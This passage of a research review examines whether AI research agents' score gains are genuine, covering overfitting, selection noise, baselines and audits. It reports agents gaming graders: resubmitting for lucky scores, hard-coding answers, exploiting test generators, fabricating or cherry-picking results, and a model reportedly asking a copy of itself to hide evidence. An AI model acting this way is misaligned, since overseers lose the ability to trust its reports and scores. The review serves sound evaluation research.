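The summaries may work because the problems are so familiar. "Use this optimizer with a batch of two million" conveys a lot to a language model trained on thousands of papers about training language models. A method for an unusual scientific problem might need a longer description, which would leave more room for overfitting. Bertran and colleagues also can't rule out that the agents had memorised parts of these public datasets during their original training, and they recommend repeating the tests on newer data.

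Human researchers' work on public benchmarks shows a similar pattern. Bertran and colleagues cite studies in which researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but most of the improvements made on the old sets carried over. A review of more than 100 Kaggle contests found little sign of serious overfitting to the public leaderboard. But a large reanalysis of automated tuning found that overfitting was common, usually mild, and occasionally bad enough that the tuning selected settings worse than the defaults.

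### Hundred-step searches

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap across a wider range of problems. It ran six agent designs on 18 machine learning tasks, including privacy, fairness and continual learning, in 324 runs of 100 steps each. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and saw only validation scores. The final test used held-out data.

Improvement here means the gain over the starting code as a fraction of the metric's full range, so a rise in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 counts as 0.10. On average, an agent's improvements on validation and test data differed by 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the design. The test improvements averaged 0.13 to 0.19, and the gap was 13% to 30% of that gain.

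These figures can't show how much of the gap is overfitting. Zou and colleagues report its absolute size, so a run that scores better on the test than on validation adds to the average just as much as one that scores worse by the same amount. Their scale also counts any result below the starting code as zero improvement, so a program that gained 0.05 on validation and lost 0.20 on the test would have a gap of 0.05, not 0.25. Because they report only one gap per run, measured at the end, readers can't see whether it widened over time.

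The results for Karpathy's autoresearch, a simple loop, are more informative because it had the most opportunity to overfit. It found its best validation score at step 91 on average, later than any other design. Its average test improvement was still 0.192, almost equal to the best agent's 0.193. Late selection evidently didn't eliminate its gains, though a loss of a few thousandths would be undetectable.

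### Why the results differ

The number of iterations explains little about whether a run overfits. Smith planned only 15 scored iterations per run, although some runs went longer, and one run collapsed on real data. Bertran and colleagues saw no such collapse in searches of up to several hundred iterations.

The size of the evaluation set matters more than the number of attempts. For models fixed in advance, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 increases the expected selection error by about a fifth, while cutting the evaluation set from 10,000 examples to 100 increases the error tenfold. Bertran and colleagues' ordinary runs used thousands of examples, while Hu and Tang's loops with the most inflated scores used 16. In the MLE-bench studies, the size varies by contest, and an agent that sets aside a tenth of a small dataset may be choosing between programs based on a few hundred examples.

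More detailed feedback gives an agent more to exploit, though it can also help the search. The agents that overfitted badly in Bertran and colleagues' work could read the validation examples, and some used them as training data. In Smith's run that collapsed, the agent saw separate results for each dataset. A similar set-up that returned only an overall score reached a lower average best score on the synthetic data, 0.823 compared with 0.861, but ten runs of each were too few to be confident of the difference. Yes-or-no feedback didn't worsen results in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, possibly because the useful changes had effects large enough to detect without a precise score.

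The way agents split the data probably accounts for most of the gap on MLE-bench. An agent that makes a new split for each attempt may keep a program because it was scored on easy examples, even if the agent never uses the same split twice. Selecting programs by score already favors lucky ones, and scoring them on different examples makes this worse. A fixed split removes much of this effect, but it doesn't help if the evaluation data differ from the real task, as in Smith's later runs.

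These studies suggest that the gains from a few hundred attempts come mostly from learning the task rather than overfitting, if the evaluation uses one fixed set of several thousand representative examples and the agent can't read them. None of the studies shows what happens after thousands of attempts on a small set, where overfitting is most likely.

### An experiment to settle the question

The missing experiment would compare reused evaluation data with fresh data while keeping everything else the same. The flight-delay task used by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka would suit it, because millions of labelled flights are available and programs train quickly. Each agent would make 1,000 attempts under one of three conditions:

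- The agent gets its scores from the same set of flights throughout.
- The agent gets its scores from a new set of the same size at every step, with the current best program scored again on each new set.
- The agent writes all 1,000 programs without seeing any scores, and the researchers then pick the best on a single set.

The researchers would repeat this with evaluation sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 flights. They would also vary the feedback, giving the agents yes-or-no answers, full scores or separate results for each flight. In another group, the agents would make their own split of the data for every attempt. The researchers would also score every program on a million other flights from the same year, without showing the agents the results.

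If reuse causes overfitting, agents in the first condition should improve on the hidden flights for a while and then stall or get worse, while those in the second keep improving. If noise is the main problem, both should stall at about the same point, and larger evaluation sets should help them equally. The third condition shows how much picking the best of 1,000 programs inflates the score when no score has influenced how the agent wrote them. If inconsistent splits are the cause, only the agents that make their own splits should fall behind.

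Comparing two conditions in the experiment would take many runs because agents vary so much. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found a spread of 0.0107 AUC between identical runs. With that spread, detecting a difference of 0.005 between conditions with 80% probability would take about 72 runs of each. Measuring inflation would probably take far fewer, since the researchers would compare two scores for the same program and most of the variation between agents would cancel out.

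## Whether the agent improved the method or exploited the grader

An agent can have bad luck or overfit while doing the task as intended. It exploits the grader when it raises its score in a way that departs from the task, which researchers often call reward hacking. For example, an agent that tunes a classifier until its settings suit a small validation set has overfitted, while one that copies the answers to those examples into its program has exploited the grader. Both programs will do badly on new data, so someone has to look at the program or at how the agent worked to know whether a drop in score came from overfitting or an exploit.

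In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, one program passed 97% of the tests the agent could see and none of the held-out ones. Another passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. *SpecBench* doesn't count the second case as deliberate exploitation. It attributes such gaps more often to programs that pass separate tests but don't work as a whole.

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *OWE-Bench*, which gave 14 models eight attempts each at 26 engineering tasks. The agents scored 18 points higher on the cases they had been given than on hidden ones. But they tried to exploit the task or its grader in only 1.3% of attempts, so exploits can't explain most of the gap.

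Exploits of research tasks come in several kinds, and a check that exposes one kind may miss another:

| Exploit | Where the extra score comes from | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmitting for a lucky score | Noise in the grader | Scoring the same submission again |
| Memorising scored examples | Answers stored in the program | New examples |
| Using regularities of the test generator | Habits of the program that creates the tests | Examples made in a different way |
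| Reaching test data | The hidden answers themselves | Records of what the agent opened, or a test stored out of its reach |

### Lottery-farming

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, describes three runs of its research agents in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each run, four to six Claude agents receive a task and a description of the metric. They submit findings, see how each one scores on a held-out metric, and compete on a shared leaderboard. They can also read one another's submissions. A run usually lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions.

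In the first run, the agents had to teach a model groups of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing ones when given the others. The best score rose steadily, but one agent abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another started optimising the held-out score directly. A third decided that the differences between its best settings were mostly noise, then made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row because only its highest score would count. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, still reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

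Arcadia's researchers call this lottery-farming. It deliberately produces the winner's curse, since one of several near-identical submissions beats the others almost entirely by luck. An honest researcher might also score the same program ten times, but would report the average rather than the best score.

The third run went much worse. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were adopting its opinions by talking to it. Language models judged the post, and the agents soon noticed that the same text had scored 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. All of them ended up resubmitting the same text in the hope of a better score, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed.

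The researchers asked the agents to try new things, changed the scoring weights and gave them a draft that a person had been writing. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. The same thing happened in a rerun with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions. The researchers think the agents prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score over later requests to do good research. They also acknowledge that asking the agents for evidence to support a fixed conclusion may have suggested that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

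A "check-in" revealed the lottery-farming in the first run. The researchers copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without the competition. Another model then rates how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour match what the researcher wanted. Sudden drops in this rating led the team to misbehaviour that they could not see from the rising score.

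Check-ins can also reveal good work. The researcher had written off the whole rerun of the blog-post task, but after a restart, one agent had stopped resubmitting its rivals' posts and begun collecting data.

The researchers point out that an agent can lie in a check-in. Asking about competition also hints at the answer they want. The submissions are better evidence, since ten near-copies in a row look suspicious whatever the agent says. But reading a couple of hundred submissions takes a long time, and the agents' language became harder to understand as the runs went on.

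### The run with no score left to raise

Arcadia's second run was by far its most successful, apparently because of a mistake in the metric. The agents had to train a model to have a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, that would survive further training. The metric was so easy that the agents reached the maximum score immediately. They then designed harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor survive random further training. A rerun with one fewer agent went much the same way.

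The researchers suggest that the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise the score. This is plausible, but it rests on two runs of one task, and the agents were still optimising scores they had designed themselves. A fairer test would use the same task but give some agents the easy metric and others a metric with room to improve. The three case studies were also chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often such runs go well or badly.

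### Two agents with opposite habits

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* shows that two agents, Claude and Codex, can behave very differently under the same instructions. The agents had to write a program that takes an imperfect transcript of a Quran recitation, identifies the verses in it and splits it by verse. The main comparison had 12 runs, three by each agent in each of two studies.

In the first study, the agents were scored on the same recordings they used for development, and the report on each failure included the correct verse. All six runs produced the same general algorithm. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and refused to add special cases for the remaining errors. Codex was already modestly ahead by then, but it continued for up to 30 experiments and finished with an average error of 0.007, compared with Claude's 0.078.

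Codex made much of that late progress by memorising answers. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. A few of those numbers may have had a legitimate use, but one program recognised a single garbled transcript and returned its answer. The instructions did not forbid this. Someone comparing only the scores would have concluded that Codex's method was 11 times better.

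For the second study, the researchers added a held-out test set and told both agents about it. They also stopped showing correct answers in the failure reports and isolated the runs more thoroughly. The memorised verse numbers disappeared, but because the researchers made these changes together, we can't tell whether telling the agents about the held-out set would have been enough.

Without the memorised answers, Codex's method still did slightly better than Claude's. Its average held-out error in identifying and dividing verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude. In the Codex run from the first section, where the error jumped to 0.5882 on held-out data, nearly all of the error came from treating one recording of something else as Quran recitation. The test set had only two such recordings, so that mistake added 0.5. Three runs per agent are too few to rank them, but the result shows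 that an agent can exploit a grader and still have a good method.

Some agents also found information the researchers hadn't meant to share. One Codex run read a Claude run's unfinished solution, and Claude runs twice left notes for future runs. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs and repeated them.

The best program, identifiable by its score as one of Codex's, now runs in the production application, with the old hand-built system as a fallback. Its held-out error was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the old system, and the paper describes this as roughly a tenfold improvement. But 0.5 of the old system's error came from misjudging one of the two recordings that weren't recitation. On the rest of the task, the new program's error was 0.079 and the old system's was 0.26, so the improvement was closer to threefold. The researchers also used the held-out scores to choose the program,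 which makes 0.079 a selection score, but a gap that large is unlikely to be just luck.

### When new test examples have the same pattern

Fresh examples catch memorised answers, but they can miss an exploit if they come from the same program as the original examples. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to speed up scientific and machine learning code. In one task, the code has to find the first number in a list that exceeds a threshold. The agents could read the program that generated the lists, which always put the only number above the threshold in the same part of the list.

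Twelve of the 36 final answers searched that part first. They were correct on every list the visible generator could produce, but wrong whenever an earlier number also exceeded the threshold. A second generator, hidden from the agents, adds an earlier match to every list, and the judge rejects all 12 answers when it uses those lists. The habit varied by model:

| Model | Answers that relied on the pattern |
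|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7 of 12 |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 5 of 9 |
| OSS-120B | 0 of 15 |

These programs gave wrong answers to inputs the task allowed. Engineers often tune programs for the inputs they expect, which is fine if the programs still work on the others. Testing on a thousand new lists from the visible generator wouldn't have exposed the problem, just as testing on data from other sources didn't expose some of the exploits in the weak-to-strong study.

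Exploits can also exaggerate a real improvement. When Budanaz and colleagues deliberately weakened their grader by reusing the same inputs, one program saved an earlier result and appeared to run 5,309 times faster than the original. On new inputs, it was 20 times faster.

### How to count a run that cheated

Once researchers find an exploit, they have to decide how to score the run, and this decision can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model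 it had tested with the same set-up.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The lowest of three estimates for GPT-5.6 puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is at least 24 times as long. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust, but it concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

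Each way of scoring attempts that cheat has a flaw. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could have. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

The same choice affects the rate at which agents beat published results. Suppose an agent honestly beats the published score on 20 of 100 tasks and uses an exploit to beat it on another ten. Its win rate is 20% if researchers count the exploits as failures, 22% if they discard those ten tasks and 30% if they count the exploits as wins. METR wanted to know what the model was capable of, but a claim to have beaten a published method needs evidence of a better method. An exploited score doesn't provide that evidence, so it is right to count it as a failure here.

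### Why a low rate of exploits may not be enough

Most runs contain no known exploit. Cole and colleagues had language models review all 2,912 attempts and checked each reported exploit by hand. They confirmed 38, of which eight earned any reward. Setting those eight to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. Attempts to tamper with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, automatic checks flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions, or 0.5%, for closer inspection.

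But when an agent keeps only its highest-scoring attempt, exploits can be rare among all attempts and still common among those it keeps. Suppose 1% of attempts are exploits and each scores higher than any honest attempt. An agent that makes 100 independent attempts and keeps the best has a 63% chance of keeping an exploit. A low rate of exploits is therefore reassuring only if they usually fail, as they mostly did in the work by Cole and colleagues and in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures.

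Exploits also tend to cluster in particular models, so an average across models is a poor guide to any one of them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave models a word-guessing game in which they could access the hidden answer and remember earlier games. Once a model had cheated, it was almost certain to cheat again, but two of the five models didn't cheat at all in that set-up. Cole and colleagues also found large differences between models. Gemini 4 Argon attempted exploits in 5.3% of its runs, compared with 1.3% of runs overall.

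Some tasks also leave agents little to exploit. In the flight-delay study, for example, agents could not raise their final scores by memorising answers because they were scored on unseen flights. Rewarding agents for high scores doesn't always make exploits more common, either. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an automated process repeatedly rewrote research agents and selected them by score. Later agents used fewer exploits on a separate set of programming tasks, although the paper's evidence doesn't show which rewrites caused the change.

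### Exploits that nobody finds

All these rates count only the exploits that somebody found. A reported rate of 1.3% would mean a true rate of 2.6% if reviewers catch half of the exploits, or 13% if they catch a tenth. It is hard to know what share they catch, because nobody has a complete list of the exploits in ordinary runs to compare with their findings.

Researchers discovered some exploits only by luck. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found stored answers to their tests. The researchers noticed because the agents passed a case that the tests happened to include and that no agent could pass legitimately. Other exploits were discovered late. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train language models, had to be re-audited after agents built training data around the test questions or submitted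 models that someone else had already trained.

Researchers can measure how many exploits they miss by planting some themselves. *BAITBENCH* (2026) puts optional shortcuts into machine learning tasks and records whether agents take them. *Aligning Autoresearch* introduces HackBench, which tests how well language models can find exploits in full records of agents' work. However, a reviewer who catches every planted shortcut may still miss one that nobody has thought of.

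Better models could also make exploits harder to detect. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. Reviewers could therefore find fewer exploits even if agents are using just as many.

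## Whether the comparison with the published method is fair

An agent's higher score may mean little if the published score was easy to beat, even if the agent didn't cheat and the data was clean. The comparison can also be unfair to the agent, for example if it had a few hours on one GPU to match a result that took months of work.

Whether a comparison is fair depends on the claim. A claim that a new method is better than an old one requires tuning and running both under the same conditions, but it doesn't matter how long the agent took to find the new one. A claim that agents are better researchers than people requires giving both similar time, money, tools and information. Prime Intellect's record from May supports a claim about the optimizer, because the speedrun fixes the model and the data. It is much weaker evidence that agents are better researchers, because there is no figure for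 how much computing the human entrants used to compare with the agents' total.

### Advantages for the agent

An agent can easily beat an untuned baseline. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) measured how far ordinary tuning can go on Karpathy's autoresearch task. They gave the same starting script to language-model agents and to classical tuning programs, which choose settings by statistics alone. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three runs.

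| Method | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Starting script | 0.991 |
| Random settings | 0.9873 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical tuner from 2011 | 0.9768 |
| Opus 4.6 combined with another classical tuner | 0.9739 |

Results for Opus and TPE varied by 0.002 to 0.003 between runs, so the two are effectively tied. An agent that improves on the starting script may therefore have done no more than a classical tuner would. The combination did better than either alone, which suggests that the language model contributes something. All these figures are selection scores, and people chose the range of settings that the classical tuners could search.

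The starting point can also create a false advantage. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) examined a language model that seemed to tune models for tabular data unusually quickly. Most of its advantage came from the sensible default settings it started with. Its own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points on the tuning data and nothing measurable on held-out data. When classical search started from the same defaults, it matched the language model within a few evaluations and then outperformed it.

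An agent may also have better materials or more time than the researchers its results are compared with. One of the AIRS-Bench wins relied on a newer language model, and Anthropic's weak-to-strong study used 800 hours of agent work.

### Disadvantages for the agent

The limits on agents can be severe. *NatureBench* gave them four hours per task, and AIRS-Bench restricted them to old pretrained models. *ResearchGym* allowed web search but gave each run only one A100 graphics processor. An agent that falls short under these conditions may have a method that would beat the published one if run with the original researchers' resources.

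Whichever side reports its best score from more attempts has an advantage. Suppose the researchers and the agent write equally good programs, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the researchers report the best of ten versions, their score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. An agent that gets one attempt will appear to trail by 1.5 points, while an agent that reports the best of 100 will appear to lead by about 1 point. Scoring the two chosen programs again on fresh data removes this bias.

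Even when researchers match the budgets, the winner can depend on whether they match training data or training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon, the optimizer that most speedrun entries build on, with the older AdamW. The comparison allowed 23 candidate settings, then used five matched seeds and a single final test. With equal amounts of training data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 main comparisons. With equal training time, Muon still did better on vision models, but AdamW did better on language models by 3% to 7%. Muon's calculations took up 56% to 70% of its training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW. These were small models running unoptimized code, so the ranking by time may not hold elsewhere. Still, a speedrun record measured in steps may not save any training time.

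### Simple search against elaborate search

When an agent system improves on a published result, its builders may credit the way it searches. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether elaborate search deserves that credit. Code-evolution systems keep a collection of programs, choose promising ones and ask a language model to change or combine them. The study compared such systems with two simple procedures:

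- **Random sampling** asks the model for many programs independently, runs them and keeps the best.
- **Sequential sampling** asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a few that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. It picks those few at random, without looking at their scores.

The table shows how often each simple procedure matched or beat the elaborate system.

| Problems | Budget for each problem | Elaborate system | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
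|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Kaggle contests | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Combinatorial optimization | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

One mathematical problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 and sequential sampling 2.63590, both slightly above the 2.63586 reported by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's closed system. However, on a problem about how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, both simple procedures found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so this gap doesn't show how much AlphaEvolve's search method added.

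The comparison also has weaknesses. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, with cheaper models for some of its work, while the simple procedures always used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study is good evidence that elaborate search has no reliable advantage at these budgets, but it doesn't show that elaborate search is worse.

Reformulating the problem mattered more than changing the search method. On one inequality, where smaller values are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the published value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three cheaper methods also reached 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that a program could search a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget.

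Hints in the prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best published answer in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Giving every method the same hints doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair, because the simple procedures did worse with ShinkaEvolve's hints than without them, perhaps because the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

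An improved mathematical bound is a real result because anyone can check it, for example by confirming that the circles in a packing don't overlap. But people wrote the problem formulation and the hints, so the bound alone is weak evidence that the search method is good.

### Agent designs chosen on 90 answers

In the study's fourth set of problems, noise made the elaborate systems look better than they were. The task was to design an agent that answers questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using at most ten calls to a small language model. The search methods scored each design by asking it the 30 questions from 2024 three times each, then chose the best. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the chosen designs on the 2025 questions.

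Accuracy fell by more than 10% from the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions for the designs found by every search method, including random sampling. It fell by only about 5% for the baseline, a majority vote that asks the same model a question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. No search had selected the majority vote for its 2024 score, so its drop probably reflects harder questions in 2025. Much of the additional drop for the searched designs probably comes from selecting them partly for lucky 2024 scores. All the searched designs did worse than the majority vote on the 2025 questions.

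Scoring the designs ten times instead of three lowered the 2024 accuracy of all the searched designs, including the one published with ShinkaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve's design and the one from random sampling were then indistinguishable. When Gideoni and colleagues scored the most promising candidates again before choosing, they found a better design by random sampling, about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. So a fair baseline can be a very simple rule that uses the same number of model calls.

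### A baseline that people had already tuned

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a harder baseline in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*. Their system, Arbor, has a coordinating agent that keeps a tree of hypotheses, with broad ideas near the root and specific changes further out. Other agents each test one change in a separate copy of the code and report the score and what they learned. The coordinator uses these lessons to propose further changes and abandon unpromising branches.

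One of Jin and colleagues' six tasks comes from the same speedrun track that Prime Intellect's agents worked on. Each system had 48 hours and started from the official Muon settings, which reach the target loss in 3,325 steps. Jin and colleagues chose tuned settings so that simply trying other values would be unlikely to produce a large gain.

| System | Steps during the search | Average over two held-out seeds |
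|---|---|---|
| Official tuned Muon | 3,325 | 3,325 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 3,325 | 3,325 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 3,275 | 3,287.5 |
| Arbor with Opus 4.6 | 3,225 | 3,237.5 |

Arbor cut the number of steps by 2.6%, and nearly all of the gain held on the new seeds. Codex did not improve on the baseline at all, which suggests that the baseline was reasonably hard to beat. But two seeds are few, and steps are counted only until a run first reaches the target loss, which is a looser test than the contest's statistical threshold. The search may also have made some use of the held-out seeds. Jin and colleagues describe rerunning the optimizer after the search, but Arbor's general procedure also uses the test evaluator during the search to decide whether to adopt a change. Arbor adopted only two of 26 candidates on this task, so there was probably little overfitting.

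The size of Arbor's achievement also depends on which optimizer one compares it with:

| Baseline on the same track | Steps | Arbor's 3,237.5 steps in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Official tuned Muon | 3,325 | 2.6% fewer |
| Muon with different public tuning | 3,250 | 0.4% fewer |
| KL-SOAP-H, another optimizer | 3,125 | 3.6% more |
| Best human entry in mid-May 2026 | 2,990 | 8.3% more |

The 3,250 figure comes from *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026), which cites ten public runs. The 3,125 figure comes from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026). These entries had to reach a low enough average loss at a fixed step, so small differences from Arbor's count mean little. Still, the table shows that Arbor beat a well-tuned baseline but not the best known result, and that better tuning of plain Muon could account for most of its lead.

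Arbor's other results show how copied scores and extra computing can complicate a comparison. Arbor with GPT-5.5 won medals in 86.4% of a set of Kaggle contests, compared with 81.8% for the best rival. Jin and colleagues took the rivals' figures from a leaderboard and an earlier paper, and the best rival had used Gemini 3 Flash. When Arbor used that model, it also scored 81.8%. Arbor clearly beat Codex when both used GPT-5.5, 86.4% to 68.2%.

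On a web-search task, Arbor raised held-out accuracy from 45.3% to 67.7%. The starting program was a minimal search agent, while the final one runs several independent searches for each question and combines the evidence. The main results don't include a majority vote over the same number of searches, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from Arbor's design rather than extra computing. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a study in which memory and skill add-ons for web agents rarely beat a plain agent with the same token budget.

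### When tuning or recombination counts as a better method

One argument for counting such gains as better methods is that the speedrun's human entrants also adjust settings and build on one another's ideas. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) argues that improving a record is harder than beating a baseline of one's own choosing, because many people have already selected the record's settings and components. An engineer who wants cheaper training also has little reason to care whether the saving came from a new idea or a better learning rate.

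The opposing view is that a gain from tuning should be credited to the tuning, and that researchers could have tuned the old method the same way. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) raises the concern that agents offer little beyond existing tuning tools if they only adjust numbers within a fixed architecture. The tie between Opus and TPE supports this, as does *NatureBench*'s finding that its agents most often succeeded by recasting a problem as standard prediction.

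Tuning can produce a better program, but this shows that the new method is better only if it still beats the old one when both are tuned equally carefully. A new combination of familiar parts can also be a better method, but finding out which parts help requires removing them one at a time and retuning the rest.

Unequal tuning can also make a good method look bad. Prime Intellect found that its agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, and gave up on promising ideas too early. It gives the example of SOAP, an optimizer the agents tried in their first session. Both agents' best entries later used SOAP on part of the model.

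Jin and colleagues acknowledge a limit to what tuning can achieve. In a task on model architecture, Arbor detected that changing one setting at a time was no longer helping much and that it needed a larger change. But finding one depended on prior judgment that the hypothesis tree couldn't supply.

### What a fair comparison must state

A claim that an agent beat a published method should state:

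- Whether the score to beat is a default, a tuned baseline or the best known result, and on what date.
- Whether someone reran the published method or copied its score from the paper.
- How many settings each side tried, and where each side started.
- What each side spent on the search in money, computing and working time, including model fees.
- What each finished method costs to train and use, in hours as well as steps.
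- Which pretrained models, data and hardware each side could use.
- Who formulated the problem, what hints they gave, and whether each side could search the web.
- How many attempts each side made, how it chose the one it reported, and whether both scores come from fresh data and several seeds.

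## How often checked gains have held up

Luck, overfitting, exploits and unequal comparisons can each make an agent's gain look bigger than it is. To find out how often this happens, someone has to check each claimed result in a batch and count how many pass. Several groups did this in 2026, but they checked different things, and a result that passes one check can fail another. For example, an agent's code may reproduce the reported score without using the method its report describes. Even code that does use that method and reproduces the score may have no advantage on new data.

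### Early evidence of misreporting

The first audits showed that agents sometimes misreport their results, but did not establish how often. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues examined Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a machine learning project from the first idea to the finished paper. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the agents made up results when experiments went badly. They also ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome.

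Shah said the problems took "a lot of sleuthing to track down". Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the findings were worth taking seriously. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the AI Scientist, said his team doesn't recommend publishing the system's output as it stands. Both systems are now old, and two systems are too few to establish a rate for agents in general.

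### AutoSOTA's improved models

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, April 2026) makes one of the largest claims to have beaten published results. The system takes a paper from a major AI conference and tries to write a program that outperforms the paper's method. Li and colleagues report 105 successes, with an average improvement of nearly 10% and about five hours of running time per paper.

Eight agents divide the work. One finds the paper's code, data and pretrained models, and another reads the results tables and picks the score to beat. Three more get the code running, repair it when it breaks and intervene when the process gets stuck. Once the system can roughly reproduce the published score, a sixth agent proposes changes and a seventh schedules the experiments. The eighth, a supervisor, is meant to reject gains that come from leaked test data or a changed evaluation.

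The formal goal is a program that scores higher than the system's own reproduction of the published method. There is no minimum margin, so a tiny improvement can count. Li and colleagues call a result a new state of the art if it beats the method from that one paper, even though someone else may already have beaten that method.

### The audit of 188 repositories

The AutoSOTA team released 188 repositories, each meant to contain an agent's report, code and results. In September, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to check them in *Beyond the Text*, but had to set aside 92, almost half, because there wasn't enough evidence for a reliable check. In 79 of these, the data or a trained model was unavailable. Another ten had no source code, and three had no report.

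Shen and colleagues asked two questions about each of the other 96. The first was whether the code matched the report. Three Claude models looked for discrepancies, and three of the human authors verified every one they found. The second was whether running the code gave the reported score. Agents reran the experiments in isolated environments, and the researchers examined the records and repeated some of the work by hand. Combining their counts gives this breakdown:

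| | Reported score reproduced | Not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatch between code and report | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| At least one mismatch | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

About a third of the auditable repositories reproduced their scores, and about a quarter passed both tests. Of all 188, only 18% had a score that the audit could confirm.

When the auditors' automatic system failed to reproduce a score, the usual causes were missing data, broken evaluation scripts and incomplete code, so the 63 failures should not be counted as 63 false claims. One repository reported an image quality score of 32.24, and the rerun reached only 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so the auditors could run only the last stage of the program. They classified the result as blocked rather than contradicted.

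Human research has similar problems. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a study by SAI Labs, which had AI agents rerun experiments from papers selected for talks at ICML in 2026. Of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 papers and more than 80% of the claims in eight papers. The AutoSOTA audit used a different standard for success, so the figures can't be compared directly, but they are a reason not to blame every failed rerun on the agent that wrote the code.

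### What a reproduced score leaves open

Eight repositories had mismatches that a rerun alone would have missed, because their scores still reproduced. The most common mismatch in the audit, with ten cases, was code that differed substantially from the method in the report.

In one repository, the task was to estimate how much a treatment helps each individual. According to the report, error fell 16%, from 0.1829 to 0.1539, because the method used each person's estimated chance of receiving the treatment as an added input. But the code used a different technique. Even if the lower error is real, a researcher relying on the report would adopt the wrong technique.

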